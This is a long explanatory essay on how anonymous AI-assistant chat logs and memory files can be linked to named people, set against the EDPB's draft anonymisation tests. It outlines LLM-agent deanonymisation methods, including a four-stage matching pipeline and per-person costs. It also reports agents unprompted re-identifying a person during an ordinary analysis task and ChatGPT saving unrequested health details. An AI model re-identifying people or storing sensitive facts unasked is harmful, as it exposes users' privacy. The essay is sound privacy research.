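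Being unique in a dataset is not the same as being identified. Sekara and colleagues acknowledge that a unique set of apps does not provide a name. To find the name, a searcher needs another source that contains both the name and some of the same points, as researchers had when they matched Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The searcher's information may also contain mistakes, whereas the points in a uniqueness test are always correct because they come from the dataset itself. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* therefore estimates the success rate of an actual attack, in which someone tries to match a record from the sample to a person in the population. Uniqueness is better understood as a measure of how much a searcher could do with good outside information.

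A high average share of correct matches is good evidence of a risk, as Rocher and colleagues conclude, but a low average does not rule it out.

### What this means for an assistant's records

No published study appears to have measured uniqueness on an assistant's own logs. The closest work uses WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. WildChat has no verified accounts, so researchers have to infer which conversations came from the same person. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), which tests how well conversations can be linked to their users, treats conversations as coming from one person if they share a scrambled IP address and two technical details of the browser. *PromptPrint* (2026), which tries to recognise 1,034 people from 20 prompts each, relies on the scrambled address to tell people apart.

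Both papers argue that mistakes in this grouping can only make people harder to recognise. That is plausible for matching, but a count of unique users could also come out too high, because two people sharing an address would look like one user with an odd mix of interests. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares WildChat with private logs from Bing Copilot, where logins and cookies identify users, and treats the WildChat results for individual users with caution. A provider could do the count itself because it has the accounts.

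Until a study measures this for AI assistants, research on phones and browsers is the best guide. The findings on browser fingerprints apply almost unchanged, because an assistant's website receives the same technical details as any other website. Those on calls and texts apply poorly, because much of what made subscribers recognisable was their network of contacts, and in an assistant's logs every user talks to the assistant.

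Session times single out users more easily in some services than in others. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026) measures uniqueness in the logs of learning software, with times to the minute. A few known actions were enough to single out most users of BookRoll, a digital textbook reader, but uniqueness was much lower for the language app Duolingo. When only a few actions were known, university students were less distinctive than secondary pupils, perhaps because they opened the textbook at the same time in lectures.

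A rough calculation with invented proportions suggests that session times would soon make the hydrologist unique, even though people have routines. Suppose that one in 200 of a billion users is active during any given five minutes of the evening. If users' activity on one evening were independent of their activity on others, five known sessions would make her unique with near certainty. In practice, someone who uses the assistant at 21:00 on Monday is more likely to do so on Tuesday, so suppose that one in five of the remaining matches also matches on each further evening. Thirteen weekday evenings, less than three weeks of use, would then leave an average of 0.02 other users who match, and she would be unique with a probability of 98%.

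But someone would have to know those times, and it is usually harder to find out when a person was typing to an assistant than where she was. Her daughter might know, and so might her employer if she used the work laptop on its network. The tracking companies would already have the times of her page visits.

The hydrologist's topics probably resemble app use, with a few very common requests and many rare ones. Knowing that she once asked for help with an email would hardly narrow the search, but a question about a flood model for a named river might be enough by itself. Topics also make her easier to find than apps do, because her questions follow from her life. Someone who knows about her job, her illness and the custody case can guess many of them without ever having seen her use the assistant, whereas a searcher using app data must know which apps are on her phone. Her memory file makes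 this easier still because it lists such facts.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes a case in which details from ChatGPT conversations combined in this way. The logs had no names in them and came from the paper's own research group, which had at most 12 possible users. An AI agent began with a rough location and an employer or university, which left a broad set of candidates. The person's role and research topic narrowed the search to a particular field, and hints about publications left only a few people. The agent then compared the dates of events in the chats with public career histories and named one person, who was a member of the group. This shows that the process can work, but one confirmed success isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

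### The record-isolation test

The EDPB's No Record Isolation test, in paragraphs 54 to 57 of the draft guidelines, is close to a test of uniqueness. A record means all the values in the data known to relate to the same individual, even if they are spread over many rows of a table. The larger the record, the less likely the data is to pass.

How the provider stores the logs therefore affects the result. If a code still links all the hydrologist's conversations, her whole year is one record. If the provider deletes the code and shuffles the conversations, and nothing in the text shows which ones belong together, each may count as a separate record with far fewer details. Even a single conversation would usually be unique, though, because two people seldom write the same paragraph.

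The test also applies mainly to the data itself, so at this stage it checks whether a record is unique in the sample. A file with one hydrologist in it fails even if the provider has several other users who are hydrologists.

Under paragraph 52, data that fails the test needs further analysis but is not automatically personal. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, welcomes this because it means a dataset with one row per person can still be anonymous.

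The draft's discussion of linkage helps show when that might be so. It mentions records of a bodily state that varies over time and that doctors measure in many patients. A long series of such readings could easily be unique, but that wouldn't help anyone find the patient unless someone had the same readings under a name. The same would be true of a list of how many milliseconds the assistant took to answer each of the hydrologist's questions. Her questions about the river, the illness and the custody hearing are also unique, but her former husband could recognise her from them without a second dataset.

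## Matching a conversation history to a named person

The hydrologist's former husband can recognise her because he already knows who has this job, this illness and this custody case, but a stranger has to learn that from another source. Matching records about the same person across different sources is called linkage. It requires the original record, a second source, details that appear in both, and a way to judge whether two similar records belong to the same person.

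In her case, the record is a year of conversations without her name. The second source might be the water authority's staff page, or the programme of a conference where she presented a flood model. The river, the employer and the type of model appear in both. The hardest part is usually judging whether they describe the same person, because other people have worked on the same river.

According to paragraph 65 of the EDPB's draft guidelines, data would probably pass the No Linkage test if the information is not recorded anywhere else and does not correlate with similar information about the same person from other contexts. For example, answers to an opinion survey might pass if they include no traceable demographic details. Conversations with an assistant seldom fit this description, because people ask about their jobs, families and illnesses, and employers, courts, clinics and social networks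 hold records of the same facts.

### Search logs and film ratings

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published logs of its users' searches, with numbers in place of names. Reporters soon identified one of the users by following clues in her searches.

Two years later, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov published an attack on the Netflix Prize data, a large set of film ratings that Netflix had released without names for a competition. They matched some of the records to public profiles on the film website IMDb. Their method compared two records' ratings and dates for the same films. Agreement on an obscure film counted more than agreement on a popular one, and the method accepted the best candidate only if it scored clearly higher than the second best.

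This method needed structured data: lists of films, scores and dates that a program could match across the two sources and compare. Conversations aren't organized that way. The hydrologist might name the river in March and call it "our catchment" in June. A human reader would understand the connection, but the 2008 program could not have used her conversations unless someone had first read them and filled in a table by hand.

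*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* repeated both attacks with AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running code or searching the web. In the Netflix test, an agent had to find one person among 1,000 from a few of that person's ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered. With eight ratings, GPT-5 and the older method both succeeded about 99% of the time. With only two, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 60% at best for the older method and 53% for Claude 4.5.

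For the AOL test, the researchers excluded people who had searched for their own names and chose 40 histories that repeatedly featured the same places, jobs or interests. An agent named ten people whose public records fitted the searches. The links were business licences, web domains, and unusual project titles or competitions. Because the 40 histories were unusually detailed, the one-in-four result can't be generalized to all AOL users. But the agent needed no purpose-built program, and the logs were almost twenty years old.

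### From forum posts to names

The largest measurements come from online forums. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers used a language model to summarise each person's posts and removed names, account names and web addresses that would have directly identified the person. An agent then searched the web for the person who had written the posts.

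The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, for a precision of 90%, and in nearly all the other cases it gave no name. Each profile cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

Two smaller tests on Reddit gave weaker results. Among 25 academics, the agent correctly identified 13 and misidentified five. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice, it correctly identified nine and misidentified one. Lermen and colleagues think the second group was harder to identify because many of its members discussed software engineering in general terms and never mentioned an employer or a project.

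An agent that searches the open web is difficult to study, because nobody can tell how much of its success comes from the search engine. The researchers therefore built a second method that works with a fixed set of candidates. It has four stages:

1. **Extract:** a language model reads what a person has written and summarises the facts that could help identify them, such as their job, town and interests.
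2. **Search:** a program converts each summary into a list of numbers, arranged so that summaries with similar meanings are close together, and finds the candidates closest to the target.
3. **Reason:** a language model compares the target with these candidates and chooses one or none.
4. **Calibrate:** each proposed match receives a confidence score, and the searcher drops those below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer names, but more of them are right.

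The first stage does the work that someone would have had to do by hand in 2008.

In the main test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. All 987 people had an account there. For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix method to lists of employers, schools, cities and programming languages.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
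|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search stage alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the gain at 99% precision comes from the reasoning stage. The search stage is good at producing a shortlist that contains the right person, but poor at separating correct matches from incorrect ones.

The 45.1% recall is less certain than it looks. At 99% precision, the method produces only four or five wrong matches among the 987 people, so one or two more can change the threshold and therefore the recall. In a separate test with the same number of accounts and the same precision, recall was 33.0%.

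That separate test measured how recall changed with the number of candidates. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Across all the pool sizes tested, starting at ten candidates, recall tended to fall by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, recall would be 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, though a pool of 100 million is more than a thousand times larger than any tested. A searcher would rarely have to consider so many people, since the hydrologist's profession and region alone would leave at most a few thousand.

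People who write more are easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in the site's largest film forum and in smaller ones, and tried to match the two sets of posts using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of those who had discussed a single film in both places, 23.2% of those who had discussed five to nine, and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. The number of words matters only indirectly here, because people who write more have more chances to mention the same thing twice.

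Another test used the Reddit histories of 5,000 people. The researchers cut each history in two, discarded a year in the middle, and looked for the later half among 10,000 candidates. They matched a third of the people at 99% precision. A user who closes one account and opens another a year later may still be recognisable. However, two halves of one account probably resemble each other more than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps apart.

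Most of these recall figures are probably higher than they would be for people who want to stay anonymous. The Hacker News users had published the link to their real names themselves, and the researchers left details of the users' employers, colleagues and favourite cafés in the text. The models may also have seen some of the posts during training. Lermen and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, since the same models did better when they had more time to reason.

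### Interviews conducted by an AI

People who write forum posts expect strangers to read them. The closest available evidence on assistant logs comes from 1,250 interviews that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published on 4 December 2025. An AI interviewer asked people, 125 of them scientists, how they used AI at work. Anthropic removed some identifying details before publication.

The interviews resemble ordinary chats in that the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details people had not given at first, as an assistant does when it asks how an injury happened. But the participants had agreed to publication. The interviewer also asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output, which is more than most users would tell an assistant in one sitting.

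Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the 125 scientists had mentioned published work in their interviews. An agent with web search looked for the publications and reported very high confidence in seven matches. Li then read the interviews and the publications, and accepted six of the matches. In the seventh, the project still seemed to be under review, though the agent had found earlier papers by much the same group of authors. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

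Finding the publication does not always identify the speaker. If a paper has five authors, any of them could be the speaker, unless the interview reveals what the speaker did on the project. Some of the six matches involved a thesis or dissertation, which has only one author.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on the same set of interviews, using 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of these to be right and rejected two because the interview contradicted the person's academic profile, for an estimated precision of 82%. With only 11 guesses, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 95%. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* separately counted six identifications. It is unclear whether these are the same six people that Li found, because neither study published the names.

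### Why nobody could check the names

No public list shows who took part in the interviews, so each team had to decide for itself whether a match was right. This check is weaker than it seems, because the researcher accepts a candidate largely on the same details that led the agent to propose it.

Even so, the best matches are unlikely to be coincidences. In each of Li's six cases, the methods, timeline, team and technical vocabulary matched the publication. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* reports that one scientist described a research philosophy in nearly the same words as a public profile.

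Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews, and their agent linked 72 of them to a named person. They repeated each search up to four times and kept a name only if it came up in at least three runs. This removed about four in ten of the names, leaving 42. A second method added one more, for a total of 43, or 3.4% of the interviews. These 43 matches are more credible than the original 72, but an agent can name the same wrong person every time.

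Wen and Li also produced 822 artificial interviews so that they could check the models' answers against known identities. A language model wrote the interviews from web pages about real people who had introduced themselves by name on Reddit, and the researchers removed the direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell them from Anthropic's real interviews. The best five of the 15 model configurations tested identified between 47% and 48% of the people.

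The models' confidence ratings helped separate correct names from wrong ones. For the six strongest configurations, between 18% and 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with between 89% and 97% of those rated high or very high confidence. A searcher could therefore discard most of the mistakes without checking anything by hand. This did not work for every model, and one was right only 44% of the time when it reported high confidence.

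Three of the models also identified between 15% and 28% of the people without searching the web, using information learned in training as the second source.

### Why scientists are easy to find

A research project is a nearly ideal detail for linking a conversation to a person because it is specific, its vocabulary is unusual, and only a few people have worked on it. Once the work is published, a free public index lists it with its authors' names. Li points out that an interview that matches nothing today may therefore become linkable when a journal accepts the paper.

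Counting only high-confidence names, the models identified 51% of the professors in the artificial interviews on average, and 90% of the names they gave for professors were right. For actors, the figures were 6% and 48%. Wen and Li explain that a professor's university, subject and publications together usually point to one person, whereas a large cast shares the credits for a film. The interviews also contained fewer of the actors' known details, which may account for part of the gap. None of these rates applies to the general population, because everyone in the collection had a public web page from which the interview took its facts.

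The hydrologist falls in between. If she has published her flood model, her questions about it are as easy to trace as a scientist's interview. Her illness and custody case probably don't appear under her name in any public source, so a stranger could hardly identify her from those conversations alone. But if one code still links the whole year of conversations, matching the flood model to her also reveals that the illness and custody case are hers.

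Li reported the findings to Anthropic the day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to publication and had been warned not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Under the GDPR, consent can give a company a legal basis for publishing personal data, but it does not make the data anonymous. The participants may not have fully understood what they were agreeing to, because the script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that nobody would attribute their answers to them personally.

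### When most people have no match

In the LinkedIn test, every target had a Hacker News account. A real searcher seldom knows whether a target has an account, and any match proposed for someone without one is wrong. The base rate, the share of targets who have a match, therefore affects how far a result can be trusted.

At 45.1% recall and 99% precision, the method would make about 451 right guesses and five wrong ones for 1,000 targets who all have an account. The table shows how these results change if fewer targets have an account but wrong guesses stay equally frequent.

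| Targets with a match | Right guesses | Wrong guesses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 451 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 100 | 45 | 4.6 | 91% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 4.6 | 9% |

The method is equally good in every row. Only the people it is applied to have changed.

In practice, wrong guesses may not stay as frequent. When the right person is among the candidates, they usually beat anyone who merely resembles them. When the right person is missing, the closest lookalike comes first and the method has to notice that nobody fits. Lermen and colleagues therefore separate the two kinds of mistake:

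Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match, and TPR is the recall. FMR is the share of targets with a match for whom the method picks someone else, and FPIR is the share of targets without a match for whom it picks anyone. The table above assumes FMR and FPIR are both 0.46%. When π is small, precision depends almost entirely on FPIR.

The researchers measured these rates on the divided Reddit histories, adding 5,000 people who had no match among the 10,000 candidates. They left out the last stage of their strongest method because that stage compares targets with one another. They report that at 90% precision, recall never fell below about 9%, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

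The test was too small to support that last result. If one target in 10,000 has a match, a recall of 9% means nine right guesses per million targets, and 90% precision then allows only one wrong guess per million. A test on 5,000 people cannot measure such a low rate, since a single mistake would already equal 200 per million. The method must have made no mistakes on those 5,000 people at the chosen threshold, but that is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 600 wrong guesses per million, which would put the precision below 2%. The evidence is much better when matches are more common. If one target in ten had a match, the precision would be at least 85% even at that error rate.

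### Base rates in real chat logs

Some services pass prompts on to an AI company without saying who wrote them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* tests whether the company could link these prompts to the earlier chats of its registered users. The test uses real conversations from WildChat and from SWE-Chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and AI coding tools. The researchers treated the oldest three quarters of each collection as the known chats and the newest quarter as the anonymous ones. They included people who had no match between the two sets.

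When the threshold was set so that the method wrongly linked 10% of the people who had no earlier chats, it correctly linked at least one conversation for about 10% of the WildChat users who had earlier chats. In SWE-Chat, it did so for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers who had earlier chats.

Suppose 1,000 people use such a service and half of them have earlier chats with the company. At the WildChat rates, the company would correctly link 50 people with earlier chats and wrongly link 50 of those without. At a rate of 60% for programmers, it would correctly link 300 and wrongly link 50. If only one in ten had earlier chats, there would be 90 wrong links in both cases, with ten correct links at the WildChat rates and 60 at the programmers' rate. These figures give upper limits on the share of links that are correct, because the method can also link someone with earlier chats to the wrong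 account.

Ordinary chats therefore seem harder to match than forum histories. The median WildChat conversation contains 45 words from the user. The average user has only seven conversations, while programmers have about 27 each and often return to the same project. In early experiments, asking a language model to choose among the closest matches did not improve the results, although the same step helped a lot for Hacker News. One likely reason is that a short request gives the model little to reason about. A year of the hydrologist's evening chats would contain far more text than the typical WildChat history, so these results probably understate how easily someone could match hers.

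This kind of link leads to an account, not directly to a name. The difference matters little to the provider, because it knows who registered the account.

### What the searcher already knows

The base rate also depends on where the search begins. If a searcher starts with the hydrologist's name and looks for her in a published sample, the base rate is the chance that she is in the sample. For a random user, that chance is one in 100,000 if the sample contains 10,000 of a billion users. When the search starts with her conversations and looks for a name, the base rate is instead the chance that the writer has a public page mentioning the same details, as scientists often do.

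Private knowledge can remove the uncertainty. If the hydrologist told a colleague she had donated her chats to a research project, the colleague would know that she was in the sample. The EDPB uses this point in an example about a table that lists patients' sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Matching a patient to a row requires knowing those details and that the patient is in the table. Friends and relatives might know this, but the institute that holds the table concludes that they are extremely unlikely to obtain the table. The same argument would be hard to make for a collection that anyone can download.

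### What cheaper matching does to the legal test

The EDPB writes in paragraphs 92 and 93 of its draft that time and cost protect people mainly when the additional information is scattered or hard to find, and that AI agents may weaken even that protection, at least for public sources. The experiments support that expectation. At 50 cents to $4 per person, trying to identify everyone in a release of 10,000 histories would cost $5,000 to $40,000 if the histories were about as long as those tested. A journalist or a former husband interested in one person would pay almost nothing. A company would struggle to argue that this effort is disproportionate, but it could still argue that the second source doesn't exist or that the searcher can't access it.

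The accuracy of the match also matters. Under paragraph 87, a technique need not be certain, but it must give someone enough confidence to distinguish the person and treat them differently. In the draft's example, an organisation guesses its employees' salaries and gets one right without knowing which one, so its technique is not effective enough. By this standard, a list of names of which a third are right might not make the data personal, but adding reliable confidence scores probably would, because a reader could then see which names to believe. The draft sets no numerical threshold, and someone might well act on a mere suspicion. A wrong match can also harm a person who did not write the conversation.

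Data that fails the linkage test needs one more check, under paragraphs 101 to 103. If the second source contains a name, as a LinkedIn profile does, the match identifies the person and the data is personal. If someone instead matches the hydrologist's conversations to an unnamed account on a forum for people with her illness, the company would have to test the combined record again. That record is more likely to fail because it contains more about her than either source alone.

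An agent can also make such a match when nobody has asked for one. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* gave agents an ordinary analysis task and two artificial tables, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person in common. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in up to 25%. An instruction to protect privacy reduced this to 7% or less for both. Each table had only ten people, so the task was far easier than searching real logs. But a contractor that asked an agent to compare de-identified conversations with a customer list could unintentionally learn who wrote one of the conversations.

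## What memories say about a person, stated or inferred

The matching methods in the forum experiments first condense a long history into a short list of facts about its writer. An assistant with memory already makes such a list for its own use and stores it with the user's account. Some entries repeat what the user wrote, and others are the software's inferences.

### How an assistant makes and uses a memory

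The main products differ in detail, but they build and use memories in much the same way. For the hydrologist, the steps might be as follows:

1. **She asks.** She writes "remember that I use metric units", and the assistant stores this as an entry.
2. **The assistant saves something unasked.** She mentions that the custody hearing has moved to March, and the assistant stores the new date because it may be useful later.
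3. **A background process summarises her chats.** It reads many conversations together and writes a description of her work, family and plans. After March, it may change "has a custody hearing in March" to "had a custody hearing in March".
4. **The assistant retrieves what seems relevant.** When she asks for help planning her spring holiday, the system looks up the hearing date and gives it to the model together with her question.

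ChatGPT has offered the first kind of memory since April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added the background process a year later and, in June 2026, began rolling out a memory system built mainly on it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the assistant can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, and can use remembered details to word a web search. ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response. Users can read a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may leave out details that the assistant can still use.

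Claude used to summarise conversations every 24 hours and now saves individual topics during the chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that paying users can also have it search their old conversations. Gemini users can type in facts for it to keep, and a setting that is on by default lets it remember details from past chats.

### What ChatGPT had stored

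The best evidence on real memories comes from ChatGPT users who used their GDPR right to get a copy of their data and then donated it. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the histories of 80 regular users, most of them in Europe or the United States, and found 2,050 memory entries belonging to 65 of the 80.

Only 4% of the entries came from a user's request. The researchers counted a request only if the message contained a word such as "remember", "save" or "forget", so they may have missed some that users worded differently. Even so, the software saved most entries without being asked.

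GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the contents of the entries. It marked 7% of them as containing data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, such as health or beliefs. Of the people with memories, 54% had at least one such entry and 35% had one about health. At the time, OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asked it to. About half of all entries described a state of mind, usually something the user wanted. One entry recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

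The model also labelled 28% of the entries as personal data, but legally, nearly all 2,050 were probably personal data for OpenAI. OpenAI keeps every entry with an account, so "User likes Nirvana" is information about an identified person even though it includes no name. On a sample of 100, human annotators agreed with the model's labels only 74% of the time.

Most entries had a clear basis in the conversation. GPT-4o classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing something the user had written, 14% as following logically from it, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The entry about Nirvana was among the weakly supported ones because the user had only asked for similar bands. Some apparently unsupported entries may have been correct, because GPT-4o had no access to files that users had uploaded. For example, ChatGPT stored one user's name after the user uploaded a file and asked for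 a cover letter.

These figures describe the older system of separate saved entries. A summary that software assembles from months of chats could contain more inferences, but the study did not measure that.

### Why an entry relates to the user

Memories that repeat the hydrologist's own words clearly relate to her. It is less obvious that an inferred memory does, since she never wrote it and may never have thought it.

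The Court of Justice's reasoning in *Nowak*, the ruling on examination answers, covers both stated and inferred memories. Peter Nowak was a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an examination and wanted to see his script. The Court reasoned that his answers showed what he knew and how he thought, that the examiners used them to assess him, and that the result could affect his career. The examiner's comments also related to him, because they expressed the examiner's opinion of his performance. They related to the examiner too, because the same information can be about more than one person.

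If the assistant stores "User is anxious about money" after the hydrologist asks several questions about legal fees, the entry is an assessment of her, much like an examiner's comment, even though software wrote it. The assistant will use the entry when it answers her.

The Court went further with people's own opinions. In *EDPS v SRB*, shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank had sent comments to the EU body that wound it up. That body passed the comments to a consultancy with codes in place of names. The Court held that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it, because it expresses that person's thinking, so there was no need to examine the comments' purpose or effect separately. By that reasoning, if the hydrologist writes that the water authority underestimates the flood risk, her message relates to her as well as to the authority, and so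 does a memory that records her view.

### Four harder cases

If the hydrologist asks about multiple sclerosis because a colleague has it, and the assistant stores "User has multiple sclerosis", that entry is the hydrologist's personal data even though it is false. Otherwise, the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected would have nothing to apply to.

Whether data is accurate depends on what it is for. In *Nowak*, the Court explained that an exam candidate cannot use the right of correction to improve wrong answers, because the script is meant to show what the candidate knew on the day. A candidate could object if the examiners had mixed up two scripts. Likewise, the hydrologist's log is accurate if it shows a mistake she made, such as typing the wrong date for the hearing, but a memory that presents that date as a fact is inaccurate. So is a memory that she is preparing for a chemistry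 test, when the student was her daughter. She can correct ChatGPT's entry, but choosing "Don't mention this again" would not be enough, because OpenAI explains that this option leaves the original source in place.

A memory can also be mainly about someone other than the user, such as "User's sister is being treated for depression". Like the hydrologist's question about her daughter's anxiety, this memory can relate to both the hydrologist and her relative, whom the provider could probably identify from the hydrologist's name. If the provider relies on explicit consent to store health data, the hydrologist can consent only for herself.

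The third case is an embedding, a list of numbers that a program makes from a text so that it can find texts with a similar meaning. A retrieval system might keep one for each of the hydrologist's chats. Nobody can read her illness in the numbers, but under paragraph 17 of the EDPB's draft, information can relate to a person even if revealing the connection takes further processing. Morris and colleagues (2023) showed that such processing is possible in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, where they exactly reconstructed 92% of passages of 32 words or word fragments from their embeddings. They could query the program that had made the embeddings, which an outsider may not be able to do, and a long chat would be harder to reconstruct. These limits hardly matter for the provider, because it stores the embedding under her account and uses it to choose what the assistant tells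 her.

Finally, the hydrologist might export her memories to move to another assistant, which Anthropic allows, and leave the file on a shared computer. The file does not contain her name, but a colleague who opens it will know whose it is if it lists her profession, town, illness and custody case. If it contains only a preference for short answers and metric units, it is probably anonymous to anyone who finds it, but it would still be personal data for the provider, which knows whose preferences they are.

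### What models infer from ordinary conversation

In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* that language models could infer facts people had not stated. They gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked about eight attributes, including age, income and place of residence. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. The clues were often incidental, such as a local name for a traffic manoeuvre, which revealed the user's city.

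Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, ran a similar test on complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The language model Llama 3.3 first removed every message in which it detected users stating their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. It then guessed those traits from the remaining messages. The scores below combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, averaged across groups and weighted by group size.

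| Attribute | Model's score | Score for always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age, in four brackets | 0.51 | 0.23 |

For typical users whose gender or country the model got right, it reached the correct answer within the first 5% of the history and did not change it afterwards. The country result may be inflated, though, because place names may have remained in the text. The researchers used software to label names and places, but they describe it only as part of a separate count of disclosures. Many Brazilians also revealed their country by writing in Portuguese.

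The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to classify users who asked technical questions as male or Western, and it classified 165 of the 360 women as men. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket. It would probably have classified the hydrologist, a woman who asks about flood models in technical language, as a man.

The researchers also tested more sensitive attributes for 212 of the Indian donors. The score was 0.71 for religion and 0.52 for how the person had voted in 2024. Most Indians are Hindu, so a model that always guessed Hindu would often be right, which makes the religion score less impressive. The same people's YouTube searches revealed religion better, with a score of 0.83, while their ChatGPT logs were the best source for age, education and voting.

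A single conversation about mental health can reveal a great deal about a person. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) generated 240 artificial chats from the profiles of people in a US health survey. One model played the user, with instructions to keep personal information private, and another played the assistant. A third model then tried to recover 21 attributes from each chat. It could recover between 33% and 41% of each profile, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of the attributes it attempted. As expected given the subject, all but one of the chats exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, but 45% exposed all six of the attributes that the researchers considered most sensitive. Long chats were not the main cause of this wider exposure.

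### How memory draws out more

Memory can also change what users reveal. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users, with attributes taken from US census records, over 80 sessions each. The assistant kept a summary of every session in both conditions but could consult its memory in only one. The researchers then tested how much a model could infer from the full set of summaries.

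By the later sessions, models could infer more about the users whose assistant had consulted its memory, and the gap generally widened over time. The users' opening messages revealed about as much in both conditions, and the difference appeared only after the assistant had replied. With memory, 38% of its replies mentioned or assumed something from an earlier session, and users often confirmed it. In the hydrologist's case, the assistant might suggest a recipe "for you and your daughter", and she might answer that her daughter is with her father that week, which gives the assistant a detail about the custody arrangements that nobody asked for.

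Wrong entries tended to persist. Simulated users often left a mistake uncorrected, and the assistant recorded it again. Users who wanted to keep a fact private could not correct a wrong guess without revealing the right answer. Declining to answer did not help much. When users refused to discuss health insurance, for example, the model became more likely to infer that they had none.

These were simulations, so the rates may not hold for real people. In a pilot with eight people, the assistant learned more new attributes about each of them with memory on. Telling the assistant not to mention or presuppose personal attributes unless the user raised them reduced what a model could infer to about the level without memory, and kept most of the improvement in its answers.

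### The inference test

Almost any text supports some guess about its author, so the EDPB has to define which guesses matter. Under its draft, data fail the No Inference test if they support a "specific and meaningful" conclusion (paragraphs 66 to 75). A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if it is also liable to affect that person's rights and interests and depends on the data being tested.

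The draft illustrates this with the statement "Green is a popular colour". Someone might infer that a man called Connor likes green. That inference is personal data because it is about Connor, but it is based on what people in general like, so the original statement remains anonymous.

In another example, a company holds location tracks from a phone app, one for each user and day, with the direct identifiers removed. One track shows the same person in one residential building every weekday night and in one commercial building from 09:00 to 17:00. Anyone can infer where this person lives and works. That inference depends on the person's own track, so the data fails the test. It fails even if the file doesn't contain the addresses, because someone could attach them to the record.

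The EDPB suggests checking whether a conclusion depends on a person's data by tracing how someone reached it. If that is impossible, a company can recreate the dataset without the person's records and see whether the conclusion still follows. Suppose the provider publishes the finding that people near the river ask more about floods in spring. A reader might guess that the hydrologist does too, but the finding would be practically the same without her records, so the guess is like the one about Connor.

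Her own logs, by contrast, reveal things about her even without the account details. Her questions about doses reveal her illness, which nothing in the data outside her conversations would show. Her usage data resembles the location tracks but is less precise. The evening sessions come from an internet address near her town, and any daytime sessions might come from the water authority's network. Someone could infer her town and employer from these addresses and attach both to the record.

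Under the test, a conclusion is specific only if the person is identifiable, which is what the company is trying to find out. The draft partly deals with this problem in paragraph 72, under which the company should add harmless-looking conclusions to the data and analyse the result. A rough home location or an employer alone may identify nobody, but the two together with "hydrologist" could point to one woman. The conclusion about her illness would then also be specific.

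The test applies to the source data, and a conclusion drawn from that data must be classified separately. If a model wrongly infers from the hydrologist's technical questions that she is a man, the inference is weak evidence that someone could identify her from the logs. But if the provider stores "male" in her memory file, that entry is personal data about her, just as "Connor likes green" is personal data about Connor.

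### Memories that surface in the wrong conversation

An assistant may use a memory where it doesn't belong. CIMemories, a test that Mireshghallah and colleagues published in 2025, gives models invented user profiles and tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. The test labels which facts would be inappropriate to share in each task, according to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which also uses it.

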